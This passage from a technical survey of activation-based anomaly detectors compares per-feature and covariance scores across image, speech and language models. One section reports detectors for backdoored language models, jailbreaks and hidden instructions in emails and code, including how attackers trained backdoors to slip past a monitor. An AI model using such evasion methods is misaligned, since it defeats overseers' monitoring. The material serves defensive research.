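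The Mahalanobis detector's results also varied much more than MaSF's. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it caught 41.9% of the house numbers, while MaSF caught 89.7%. But on the DenseNet trained on house numbers, it caught 97.5% of the CIFAR-10 images, while MaSF caught 86.8%.

These detectors differ in several ways, so we can't tell from the averages which difference matters. Haroush and colleagues also varied the steps of their own method, and in one version they replaced the channel p-values with a Mahalanobis distance for each layer.

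| Within each channel | Across channels | Across layers | Anomalies caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Simes | Fisher | 96.4 |
| Maximum | Fisher | Fisher | 95.3 |
| Maximum | Simes | Simes | 95.3 |
| Maximum | Fisher | Simes | 90.1 |
| Average | Simes | Fisher | 91.1 |
| Average | Fisher | Fisher | 89.8 |
| Average | Mahalanobis | Fisher | 86.7 |

The last three rows come closest to a fair comparison. With channel averages as the input and Fisher's method across layers, both per-channel rules beat the full covariance by three to four points. Taking the maximum of each grid instead of its average added another five points, probably because averaging dilutes local responses.

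This is only weak evidence that correlations are useless, because the covariance was hard to estimate. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. When Haroush and colleagues gave each class its own covariance, they detected none of the anomalies in any of the three collections with the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Using a random quarter of the channels raised the detection rate to between 42% and 83%.

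Simes' test is best at finding a few extreme p-values, so it may outperform Fisher's method because only a few channels respond to an anomaly. Haroush and colleagues mention that the channels may instead be so strongly correlated that adding up their p-values mostly adds noise. Another of their experiments favours this second explanation, because a version of MaSF that used a random 10% of the channels still caught 95.2% of anomalies. If only a few channels carried the signal, a random tenth would usually miss them.

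Most of MaSF's success came from combining layers. The best version that used a single layer near the end of the network caught only 64.7% of anomalies. But the early layers hurt detection when the anomalies resemble the normal data. With CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as anomalous, or the reverse, MaSF did worse than checking how confident the classifier was. Giving the final layer more weight helped, but the best weighting still averaged an AUROC of only 75.8% over these pairs, against 82.0% for the confidence check.

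Extra weight on the final layer also made the limited resolution of empirical p-values a problem. With 500 reference images per class and 100 channels in that layer, many normal and anomalous images received the same lowest possible p-value. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, giving half the weight to the final layer reduced the share of house-number images detected at a 5% false positive rate from about 90% to zero. The AUROC was still 90%, so anyone checking only AUROC would have missed the failure.

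### What the false-alarm guarantee requires

MaSF outputs a p-value, so flagging every input with a p-value below 0.05 should flag at most 5% of normal inputs. This holds only if the normal images in the final comparison were not used in training the network. A network's activations on training images may differ systematically from those on new images, which would make normal new images look unusual.

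The guarantee also depends on the class. A normal image that the network misclassifies gets compared with the wrong reference images, and the detector may flag it for that reason. Haroush and colleagues prove that the false positive rate is at most

$$\alpha\,P(\text{correct class})+P(\text{wrong class}).$$

For a 5% test, the bound is 9.75% if the classifier is 95% accurate and 28.75% if it is 75% accurate. A stricter version of the test computes a p-value for every class and uses the largest, so it flags an image only if the image is unusual for every class. This keeps the rate at or below $\alpha$ whatever the classifier's accuracy. Both results are averages over possible sets of held-out images, so the limitation that Bates and colleagues pointed out applies to them too.

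This guarantee doesn't apply to the benchmark figures above, because Haroush and colleagues used training images for every comparison and set the threshold on normal test images. They repeated the experiment with held-out images for the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. MaSF caught 98.1% of anomalies, the same as the average of its earlier results on those networks, so adding the guarantee had almost no effect on detection. However, they needed 800 held-out images per class, and they left out CIFAR-100 because it didn't have enough.

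### Searching for the most anomalous neurons

Subset scanning searches for the group of neurons whose p-values give the strongest evidence of an anomaly, and uses the strength of that evidence as the outlier score. It therefore shows which neurons were responsible for the score, which Simes' and Fisher's rules do not. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues, 2020) applied it to speech recognition, where the anomalies were recordings that an attacker had altered slightly to make the system transcribe a sentence of the attacker's choice.

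The detector first computes an empirical p-value for every neuron in one layer. This is the share of clean recordings that activated the neuron at least as strongly as the recording being tested. The detector then scores a subset of neurons with the Berk–Jones statistic, which compares the share of the subset's p-values below some cutoff $\alpha$ with the share $\alpha$ expected by chance. The outlier score is the highest value over all subsets and all cutoffs up to a limit, which Akinwande and colleagues set at 0.5.

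A layer of $d$ neurons has $2^d$ subsets, far too many to check, but sorting the neurons by p-value reduces the search to $d$ subsets. For a fixed cutoff, suppose a subset has more neurons with p-values below the cutoff than expected. Its score rises if we add another neuron below the cutoff and falls if we add one above it, so the best subset for that cutoff contains every neuron below it and no others. Raising the cutoff adds neurons in order of p-value, which leaves only $d$ candidates: the neuron with the smallest p-value, the two with the smallest, and so on. Neill, who proved the general result in 2012, called it the linear-time subset scanning property.

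All the neurons in a winning subset are below the cutoff, which simplifies the Berk–Jones statistic. If $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest p-value, the score is

$$F=\max_k\; k\,\ln\frac{1}{p_{(k)}} .$$

Akinwande and colleagues used 800 clean recordings as reference data for DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser. In the best layer, the AUROC was 0.973 on one collection and 0.982 on another. An earlier defence, which checks whether parts of a recording give a transcription consistent with the whole, had AUROCs of 0.936 and 0.930. On a second recogniser, Lingvo, against a stronger attack, the best layer's AUROC was only 0.755.

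For the second collection, the other three layers of DeepSpeech gave very different results, with AUROCs of 0.568, 0.527 and 0.038. An AUROC of 0.038 means that altered recordings almost always scored lower than clean ones. This is probably because the p-values are one-sided, so an attack that lowers activations makes an input look more normal than it should. A user with no examples of attacks couldn't know which layer to trust, so the best-layer figures are too optimistic for a real detector.

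### Generated images and groups of inputs

*Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (Cintas, Speakman and colleagues, 2021) used the same method to detect images made by generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two networks trained together, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. Scanning the discriminator's activations one image at a time gave an AUROC of 0.950 for faces from PGGAN, which generates whole images, and 0.999 for StarGAN, which edits photographs. FakeSpotter, a detector trained for fake faces, reached 0.985 on PGGAN and 0.881 on StarGAN.

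This success comes partly from the choice of network, because each discriminator had already been trained to tell its own generator's images from real ones. Labelled fakes had therefore shaped the activations, even though the scan used only real images as reference data. The choice of layer again mattered greatly, with the AUROC for single images in StarGAN's discriminator ranging from 0.225 in the first layer to 0.997 in the fifth.

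Cintas and colleagues also scanned groups of images for a subset of images and a subset of neurons that are unusual together. With the neurons fixed, the search sorts the images by their share of small p-values and finds the best subset exactly. It then fixes those images and does the same for the neurons, and repeats the two steps. It can stop at a combination that neither step improves but that isn't the best overall, so it restarts several times from random subsets. The AUROC rose to 0.999 for PGGAN and 1.0 for StarGAN, but these figures are for separating groups containing fakes from groups of real images, which is easier than judging a single image.

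These scans need the reference activations of every neuron. *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (Akumu, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) replaced the stored values with a histogram for each neuron. This cut memory use by about 30% and made computing p-values up to four times faster, with similar detection results.

Akumu and colleagues also dealt with ties, which are common because many networks set negative activations to zero. Suppose a neuron is zero on 90% of the reference inputs and on the new one. Counting reference values greater than or equal to zero gives a p-value of 1, while counting only greater values gives 0.1. They keep the whole range from 0.1 to 1 and draw a number from it at random when they need a single p-value. Always using the upper end would make p-values too large on average and hide some anomalies.

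### True and false sentences in language models

In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) applied group scanning to the language models BERT (768 neurons per layer) and OPT-6.7B (4,096). The reference data were true sentences about cities, such as one placing Nakuru in Kenya. Each test set contained 800 sentences, of which 10% were false, such as one placing Surrey in Kenya. Because false sentences might raise some activations and lower others, the researchers scanned each tail separately and flagged every sentence that either scan selected. They used higher criticism instead of Berk–Jones, with cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.5.

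The baseline was a classifier trained on 1,739 labelled false sentences about other topics. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that were false, and recall is the share of false sentences that were flagged.

| Model and layer | Scan: precision | Scan: recall | Classifier: precision | Classifier: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 10 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
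| OPT, layer 20 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| OPT, layer 24 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.75 |

Flagging sentences at random would give a precision of 0.10, so neither method found much in BERT. In layer 20 of OPT, the scan flagged about 108 sentences, of which about 48 were false. Its false positive rate was roughly 8%, compared with 17% for the classifier, which caught 11 more of the false sentences. At layer 24 the scan was more precise, but its precision varied so much between test sets (a standard deviation of 0.27) that the average is unreliable. An alternative scan with two-sided p-values had a precision of only about 0.15 on both layers.

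The models were given these sentences and did not generate them, though Rateike and colleagues describe the task as detecting hallucinations. The experiment shows that OPT's activations differ somewhat between true and false sentences about cities. The difference may reflect falsehood, or just an unlikely pairing of a city and a country. The method also needs a batch of sentences, so the results don't measure how well it would score a single prompt.

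### Why scans select too many neurons

The Berk–Jones statistic assumes that someone chose the subset before seeing the p-values. A scan chooses the subset because its p-values are small, so it finds apparent evidence even in a normal input. We can see how much from the formula above. If $d$ p-values are independent and the input is normal, $p_{(k)}$ is close to $k/d$, and the $k$ smallest p-values score about

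$$k\,\ln\frac{d}{k}.$$

This is largest at $k=d/e$, or about 37% of the neurons, where the score is also $d/e$. With 4,096 neurons, the scan therefore selects about 1,500 of them on a normal input, and the score is about 1,507, with a standard deviation of about 31. Limiting the cutoff to 0.5 makes no difference because the maximum is at 0.37.

The scan misses sparse anomalies because it almost always selects a large p-value cutoff. Raising the threshold would correct for a high score that was the same for every input, but it wouldn't fix this. Suppose an anomaly pushes the p-values of 64 neurons close to zero. The number of neurons below 0.37 and the score would each rise by about 40, which is only 1.3 standard deviations. The ordinary Berk–Jones statistic, computed over the whole layer, would easily detect the same anomaly, because at least 64 neurons would have p-values below 0.001, when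 about four are expected.

In *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs*, Wang, Neill and Chen (2022) found this fault in scans of networks, such as maps of neighbouring counties, where a subset must be connected. They simulated graphs with no anomaly and compared cutoffs of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09. The scan scored highest at 0.09 in every graph, and the subset it chose included almost all the nodes that were below the cutoff by chance.

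They fix this by replacing the expected share of p-values below the cutoff, $\alpha$, with $\alpha'(N,\alpha)$, the largest such share that a search would find by chance in a subset of $N$ nodes. To estimate $\alpha'$, they give every node a random p-value, run the search, and average the results of 200 trials. A subset then scores highly only if its share of p-values below $\alpha$ exceeds the largest share expected by chance at the same size and cutoff.

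Wang and colleagues designed this correction for graphs, but we can estimate its effect on a layer of neurons. Any subset of neurons is allowed, so the search would collect all of the roughly $\alpha d$ neurons that fall below the cutoff by chance. The corrected score therefore compares the number of neurons below the cutoff with the number expected in the whole layer, much as the ordinary Berk–Jones statistic does. A simpler partial fix is to limit the cutoff. With a limit of 0.05, the anomaly in 64 neurons would raise the score by about 4.4 standard deviations instead of 1.3.

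The fault may help explain why, in one PGGAN layer, the scan wrongly flagged about 6% of the real images when half of a group was generated, but about 11% when only a tenth was. In the second case, more than half of the images it selected were real. Higher criticism instead favours small subsets. By the same calculation, its score for a normal input across 4,096 neurons is about 62 at a cutoff of 0.05 and 45 at 0.5. Cintas and colleagues found that higher criticism still did worse than Berk–Jones on one layer of a GAN trained on handwritten digits, with an AUROC of 0.661 against 0.956.

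### The change from one layer to the next

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, treat features as independent within a layer but model the correlations between layers. Their detector reads the activations at the last token of a prompt, before the model has written anything. It doesn't score the vectors themselves but the change from each layer to the next,

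$$\delta_\ell=h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell ,$$

which is what one layer's attention and MLP add to the residual stream. The idea is that an attack forces the model to change course abruptly at some depth, and that such a jump shows up more clearly in the changes than in the running total.

The detector scores each layer's change with a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, using means and standard deviations from 200 clean prompts. It then converts each layer's distance into a z-score and computes a full Mahalanobis distance on the z-scores, using a covariance matrix estimated with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

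This division suits the small amount of reference data, because the covariance of 32 layer distances has only 528 distinct entries, while that of 4,096 activations has 8.4 million. The second stage also flags layer distances that are unusually small or unusual in combination. For example, an input with every activation at its mean would score zero in each layer, and the final distance would flag it.

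Min and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger, then does what the attacker trained it to do, in this case insult the user or refuse to help. Four models, two behaviours and seven kinds of trigger gave 56 combinations. The table shows the average percentage of attacks that succeeded despite each defence, for the three models on which they ran every defence.

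| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layerwise fingerprints | 4.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| CleanGen (compares outputs with a clean model) | 1.3 | 3.7 | 12.3 |
| Pruning small weights | 2.5 | 39.9 | 99.6 |
| CROW (retrains for consistency between layers) | 16.2 | 74.3 | 99.9 |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 19.3 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 30.4 | 81.9 | 92.7 |

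On the fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, 1.3% of attacks succeeded. The averages for this model and for Llama leave out one backdoored version of each, in which about 77% of attacks got past the detector. Min and colleagues exclude these versions because they misbehaved even on clean prompts, so clean and triggered activations looked alike. Including them raises the averages to 6.8% and 9.4%. The detector would not have helped with these versions, though an operator would probably notice a model that insults people without a trigger.

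The fingerprints also raised more false alarms than intended. They were meant to flag 10% of clean prompts, but the averages for the four models were between 12.5% and 15.7%. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation with only 200 examples, though random variation should produce rates below the target about as often as above it. The way they set the threshold may also be a cause. They left out each clean prompt in turn when estimating the covariance between layers, but apparently not when estimating the means and standard deviations within layers, which would make the clean prompts look slightly too normal.

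None of the defences in the table is another outlier score on activations, so we can't tell from the comparison whether a full covariance within each layer would have done better. Using all the layers helped on Qwen2.5-7B, where 0.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.2% when the score used only the third-from-last layer. On Gemma, the single layer did slightly better, at 0.1% against 0.7%. Combining layers can also weaken a strong signal. For one trigger on Llama, 30% of attacks succeeded against the combined score and 0.5% against the single-layer score.

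An attacker who knows about the detector can train the backdoor to keep the score low. With a moderate level of this training on Llama, between 35% and 98.5% of attacks got past the single-layer detector, depending on the trigger, but at most 15.5% got past the combined detector. With a stronger level, 76.5% of attacks using one of the three triggers got past the combined detector.

The same method also detected jailbreaks in models without backdoors. For prompts asking the model to play an unrestricted AI, the AUROC was 0.93 to 1.00. For harmful requests in plain language, it ranged from 0.65 on Llama to 0.94 on Qwen2.5-14B. A classifier trained on labelled attacks reached at least 0.98 on the same plain requests, so the models' internal computation contained more information about harm than the fingerprints captured. The experiment included no harmless prompts in the role-play style, so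 the high scores for role-play prompts may largely reflect their unusual style.

Min and colleagues also hid instructions in emails and programming questions that the model had to process. The detector caught every hidden instruction written as ordinary text, at false positive rates of 13% to 19%. Malicious code was harder to detect among programming questions, where code is normal. The detector for Llama caught 43% of it there, compared with 100% in emails. Ordinary instructions did not work as reference data for emails or code, so these tests needed reference data from the same setting.

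The detector was close to chance at predicting which questions about common misconceptions a model would get wrong, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.58. It was run only on the question, and a question that leads a model into error can look ordinary.

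## What is lost when dimensions are treated as independent

The per-feature rules described so far ignore how features vary together, and most of them set their cutoffs as if the features were independent. They can therefore miss anomalies when each feature is ordinary but the combination is unusual, and raise false alarms when many features deviate together for a harmless reason. Setting the cutoff on held-out reference data fixes the false alarms but not the missed anomalies. In language models, it is also doubtful that scoring a single coordinate makes sense.

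### Ordinary values in an unusual combination

Suppose two Gaussian features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, have a correlation of 0.95. A new input has the values (1.5, −1.5). Neither value is unusual on its own, since a Gaussian feature is at least 1.5 standard deviations from its mean about 13% of the time. The squared z-scores add up to 4.5, below the cutoff of 5.99 that would flag 5% of inputs if the features were independent.

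The squared Mahalanobis distance of the same point is 90. The principal axes are the two diagonals, as in the earlier example with two entries. The variance is 1.95 along the diagonal through (1, 1) but only 0.05 along the diagonal through (1, −1), and the new point lies on the second. The point's squared Euclidean distance from the mean is 4.5, and dividing by 0.05 gives 90. A normal input would score at least that high about three times in $10^{20}$.

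The point (1.5, 1.5) has the same two absolute z-scores, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is only 2.3. A rule that uses only the absolute z-scores must give both points the same outlier score, whether it adds them, takes the largest or counts how many are moderately large.

### Small correlations among thousands of features

Now take 4,096 Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1, and let every pair have a correlation of 0.1. This happens, for example, if a hidden factor $y$ accounts for a tenth of each feature's variance:

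$$x_i=\sqrt{0.1}\,y+\sqrt{0.9}\,\varepsilon_i ,$$

where $y$ and all the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent standard Gaussians. The sum of squares is then approximately

$$Q\approx 3{,}686+410\,y^2 .$$

The score's mean is still 4,096, but its standard deviation rises from 90.5 to 586. Assuming independence, the cutoff for a 5% false positive rate is 4,246. The score exceeds this cutoff whenever $y$ is more than about 1.17 from zero, so the detector flags roughly a quarter of normal inputs. Even if every correlation were only 0.01, it would flag about 8%.

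The builder can correct this without modelling the correlations by setting the cutoff on held-out reference inputs, which raises it to about 5,270 in this example. MaSF, the image detector built from channel p-values, handles the correlation between layers this way.

Calibration does not change any input's score, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. In the two-feature example, a cutoff low enough to flag (1.5, −1.5) would also flag about 13% of normal inputs. Suppose an anomaly raises half of 4,096 features by 0.3 standard deviations and lowers the other half by the same amount. If the features are independent, the sum of squares catches this anomaly 99% of the time. With correlations of 0.1 and a calibrated cutoff, it catches the anomaly only about 9% of the time, because variation in the hidden factor masks it. The Mahalanobis distance still catches it more than 99% of the time if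 the covariance is known.

Some anomalies are harder to find with the full covariance. If all 4,096 features rise by 0.3, the Mahalanobis distance flags the input hardly more often than a normal one, while the calibrated sum of squares flags it about 16% of the time. The Mahalanobis distance gives this rise little weight because the average of all the features already varies between normal inputs with a standard deviation of 0.32.

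Calibration also does not control which normal inputs the detector flags. In this example, nearly all the remaining false alarms come from inputs with an extreme value of $y$. If $y$ were related to prompt length, the detector would mostly flag very long or very short prompts, even with a correct overall false positive rate.

### A test on sentences

*How is BERT surprised?* compares detectors that model correlations between activations with detectors that ignore them, using RoBERTa, a language model with 768 activations per token. The test set had 67,000 pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one containing an error, such as "These casseroles disgusts Kayla." The researchers fitted a Gaussian to the activations from 1,000 ordinary sentences and scored each test sentence by adding up the improbability of its tokens. A pair counted as correct if the sentence with the error had the higher score,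 so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Covariance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.830 |
| Diagonal (a separate variance for each coordinate) | 0.755 |
| Spherical (one variance for all coordinates) | 0.752 |

Ignoring correlations lowered performance by 7.5 points, almost a quarter of the full model's advantage over guessing. Giving each coordinate its own variance hardly helped, so nearly all the benefit of the full covariance came from the correlations between coordinates. Replacing the single Gaussian with a mixture of eight added only another two points.

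The reference data were large enough to estimate the relations between dimensions. A thousand sentences of about 15 tokens each give some 15,000 vectors, or 20 per dimension. In the MaSF experiments, where the covariance was harder to estimate, per-channel rules did better.

### Concepts that do not line up with coordinates

A per-feature score is easiest to justify if each coordinate stands for something. In the tables of medical records discussed earlier, each column did. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a different arrangement for neural networks, in which a feature of the input corresponds to a direction in activation space. A direction can run along one coordinate axis, but it can also combine many coordinates. (In this literature, "feature" means a property of the input, such as a curve in an image, and not a single entry of the vector.)

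A network can also represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* sometimes arranged features in regular shapes, such as a pentagon, where five features share two dimensions and neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart. If the first feature points along the horizontal axis, the features' horizontal coordinates are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A horizontal value of −0.81 could therefore come from either of two features, and telling them apart requires the vertical coordinate.

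When features overlap, they interfere, so activating one also changes the apparent strength of others. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), storing more features can be worth the interference, mainly when each feature is rarely active. Interference is also small in high dimensions, because the cosine of the angle between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically only about 1/64. The review notes that research on superposition often uses simplified models, so exactly how features are arranged in a large language model is less certain.

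Because of superposition, one unusual concept can appear as a slight shift in thousands of coordinates. A detector that scores each coordinate separately and keeps only the largest score usually misses it.

Some coordinates correspond to features. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the example of neurons in InceptionV1, an image network, that respond to curves. It uses the term "privileged basis" for a representation that encourages features to align with its coordinates. This can happen when a network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, as in the hidden layer of an MLP. The residual stream of a language model has no such step, so scoring its coordinates separately is harder to justify than scoring the channels of an image network separately.

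### Rotating the axes

A rotation describes the same activations in different coordinates. If $R$ is a rotation matrix, each vector $z$ becomes $Rz$, the reference mean becomes $R\mu$ and the covariance becomes $R\Sigma R^\top$. The Mahalanobis distance stays the same:

$$(Rz-R\mu)^\top\left(R\Sigma R^\top\right)^{-1}(Rz-R\mu)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

Per-feature scores generally change when the axes are rotated. If we rotate the axes in the two-feature example by 45 degrees, the point (1.5, −1.5) has coordinates with absolute values 0 and 2.12. The standard deviations along the new axes are 1.40 and 0.22, so the absolute z-scores are 0 and 9.5. The sum of their squares is 90, which equals the squared Mahalanobis distance. A per-feature detector that missed the anomaly on the old axes would easily catch it on the new ones.

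In many language models, the residual stream can be rotated without changing the output. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) uses this property to run models with low-precision numbers. It multiplies the weights that write to the residual stream by a rotation and the weights that read from it by the inverse. Between the two, a normalisation step called RMSNorm divides each vector by its length. A rotation does not change lengths, so rotating a vector before this step gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. (RMSNorm also rescales individual coordinates, but *QuaRot* first moves that rescaling into the neighbouring weights.) *ConQuR* (2026) relies on the same property and notes that every layer must use the same rotation, because all the layers share one residual stream.

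Two models can therefore give identical answers to every prompt even though a per-feature detector scores their activations differently. Ashkboos and colleagues could not make the whole change inside the MLP by editing the weights alone, so they added a computation that runs each time the model does.

Scoring the principal components of the reference data, which are uncorrelated, avoids arbitrary axes. But finding them requires the full covariance matrix, which per-feature methods were meant to avoid. Principal axes are also perpendicular, so they cannot match thousands of overlapping concepts. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find those concepts directly. Another compromise is to score small groups of correlated coordinates together.

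### Coordinates with enormous values

Training does not treat all coordinates alike, even though a rotation would leave the output unchanged. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few entries of the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. They call an activation massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median.

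In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in only two of the 4,096 coordinates, 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. They arise abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. In other models, they also occur at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

Chen, Tian and colleagues made similar measurements on 24 newer models in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026). The first two rows below come from Sun and colleagues, and the others come from Chen and colleagues.

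| Model | Largest activation | Median | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 13,000 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 24,000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,600 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,000 |

Chen and colleagues count 20 of the 24 models as having massive activations, although the values they list for two of the 20 give ratios below 1,000. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size, so size alone does not explain the differences between models.

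These large values hardly depend on the input. Across 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations to zero, the model's average accuracy on five question-answering tasks fell from 69% to 37%, but it did not change when they set the same activations to their average values. Accuracy therefore depends on these values being large, but their small variations carry almost no information.

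Changing the architecture does not always eliminate massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for the answer. The massive activations reappeared inside that channel, again in a fixed coordinate at the first token. Sun and colleagues did eliminate them by adding trainable bias terms to attention. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that earlier work had not explained why they appear in one coordinate rather than another.

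A large coordinate can dominate the Euclidean distance. At the first token of LLaMA2-7B, the two massive coordinates have standard deviations of 141 and 83, compared with about 0.5 for typical coordinates. These figures suggest that the two account for about 95% of the average squared distance from the mean, although they carry almost no information about the text.

Converting each coordinate to a z-score corrects this if all the vectors come from the same kind of token. Suppose instead that the reference data include every token, and one token in 500 has a value near 2,557 in some coordinate while the rest have values near 0. The standard deviation of that coordinate is then about 114. Every massive activation has a z-score of about 22, so a detector that flags extreme scores will flag harmless first tokens. Meanwhile, a shift of 50 at an ordinary token has a z-score below 0.5, although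 it is about 100 times the usual variation at such tokens. Using the full covariance reduces the problem, because the two massive coordinates normally become large together, and a shift in only one of them breaks that pattern. The simplest remedy is to fit separate statistics for tokens with massive activations or exclude them.

Rotation spreads these outliers across many coordinates, so they no longer stand out in any one. Ashkboos and colleagues use a rotation that mixes every coordinate equally, apart from signs. With 4,096 coordinates, it would turn a single value of 2,622 into a contribution of plus or minus 41 in every coordinate. Changing the axes this way turns a sparse outlier into a dense one, although the activation is the same.

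### Scoring only the correlations

If per-feature scores miss the relations between features, a detector could instead score those relations and remove the per-feature part. Researchers at Anthropic tried this in 2022. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, subtracted the diagonal Mahalanobis distance from the full one:

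$$S(x)=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)-(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

The matrix $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ keeps the variances and sets all the covariances to zero. The simplified relative Mahalanobis distance uses this matrix and adapts the relative distance of Ren and colleagues to prompts, which have no natural classes.

Like the relative distance, the score compares two Gaussian densities, here one without correlations between features and one with them. It implicitly assumes that anomalies have the usual variation in each feature but lack the usual correlations between features. The example with a correlation of 0.95 shows how strong this assumption is.

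| Input | Full distance | Diagonal distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, −1.5) | 90 | 4.5 | 85.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.3 | 4.5 | −2.2 |
| (5, 5) | 25.6 | 50 | −24.4 |

The difference identifies the broken relation clearly, but it ranks (5, 5) as the most normal of the four inputs, although both features are five standard deviations from their means. If the reference features were uncorrelated, the difference would be zero for every input.

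Bai and colleagues took their reference prompts from conversations in which people sought help, and their anomalous prompts from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. The best AUROC was about 0.85, from the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters. This figure is slightly optimistic for a real detector because it is the best result over all the layers and model sizes they tested. The difference outperformed the plain Mahalanobis distance at every one of those layers and sizes.

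They also reached an AUROC of 0.94 with a different method, a linear probe trained on the activations using ten harmful prompts, copied to match the number of helpful ones. Given the same ten prompts, a model of only 13 million parameters reached 0.86, about as good as the best result without harmful examples. The improvement to 0.94 therefore shows the value of a few labelled anomalies, not of subtracting the diagonal distance.

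The plain distance did better in later tests on models with a trusted and an untrusted persona. Mallen and colleagues compared the two scores using seven kinds of probe. Average AUROCs were 0.90 to 0.95 for the plain distance and 0.88 to 0.91 for the modified one. For one kind of probe, more than half the average loss came from a single dataset, about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, where the AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.71. Johnston and colleagues also found in preliminary experiments that the modified distance performed poorly, and dropped it without reporting figures.

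These results conflict with the earlier ones less directly than they seem to. Mallen and colleagues applied the distance to probe outputs, one number per layer, rather than to thousands of raw activations. With so few dimensions, the subtraction may have had little irrelevant variation to remove. They also describe their modification as subtracting the diagonal from the covariance matrix, which, taken literally, differs from subtracting one distance from another. The resulting matrix has zeros on its diagonal, so it cannot serve as a covariance, and the squared "distance" can be negative.

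Fine-tuning is another possible reason, because in both later studies the researchers had fine-tuned the models on the kind of question used in the test. Fine-tuning also removed the benefit of the subtraction that Ren and colleagues proposed, in the virtual-assistant experiment described earlier and in a test of a vision transformer with CIFAR-100 images as the normal data and CIFAR-10 images as the anomalies.

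In the 2022 experiment, the difference between the full and diagonal distances helped to distinguish harmful prompts from helpful ones. This difference would be constant if activations were uncorrelated, so its success shows that correlations can help to separate the two kinds of prompt. Unusual values in single features may also be useful. Bai and colleagues compared the difference with the full distance but did not report results for the diagonal distance alone, which would have measured how much a detector loses by treating activations as independent.

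## Scoring small subspaces and combining many of them

A subspace score uses a few features at a time. It can detect an unusual relation between those features, which per-feature scores miss, and it avoids the noise that irrelevant dimensions add to a distance over the whole vector. The right features are hard to find because there are far too many subsets to try and the useful one differs from anomaly to anomaly.

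### The number of possible subspaces

A set of 4,096 features contains 8,386,560 pairs and about 11.4 billion triples. Scoring every pair is feasible and requires no matrix inverse, though it uses as many correlations as a full covariance matrix contains. Scoring every triple is impractical because, at one microsecond per triple, a single activation vector would take more than three hours.

Picking subspaces at random avoids the search. Suppose an anomaly is visible only when $m$ particular features appear together. The chance that a random subspace of $k$ out of $d$ features contains all of them is

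$$\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{k-i}{d-i}\approx\left(\frac kd\right)^m .$$

| Features in the subspace | 1 relevant feature | 2 relevant features | 3 relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| 64 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 4,160 | 1 in 275,000 |
| 2,048 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 |

A detector needs about 12,500 random subspaces of 64 features for a 95% chance of including a given pair at least once. Subspaces of 2,048 features include the pair far more often, but each one that does also contains 2,046 irrelevant features.

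### Why the most extreme subspace misleads

With enough subspaces, every input looks unusual in at least one, so scoring each input by its most unusual subspace is unreliable. Zimek and colleagues call this data-snooping bias and illustrate it with independent Gaussian features. A normal vector has a 97% chance of staying within three standard deviations of the mean on all of 10 features, but only a 7% chance on all of 1,000. With 4,096 features, only about one normal vector in 64,000 would stay within that range on all of them.

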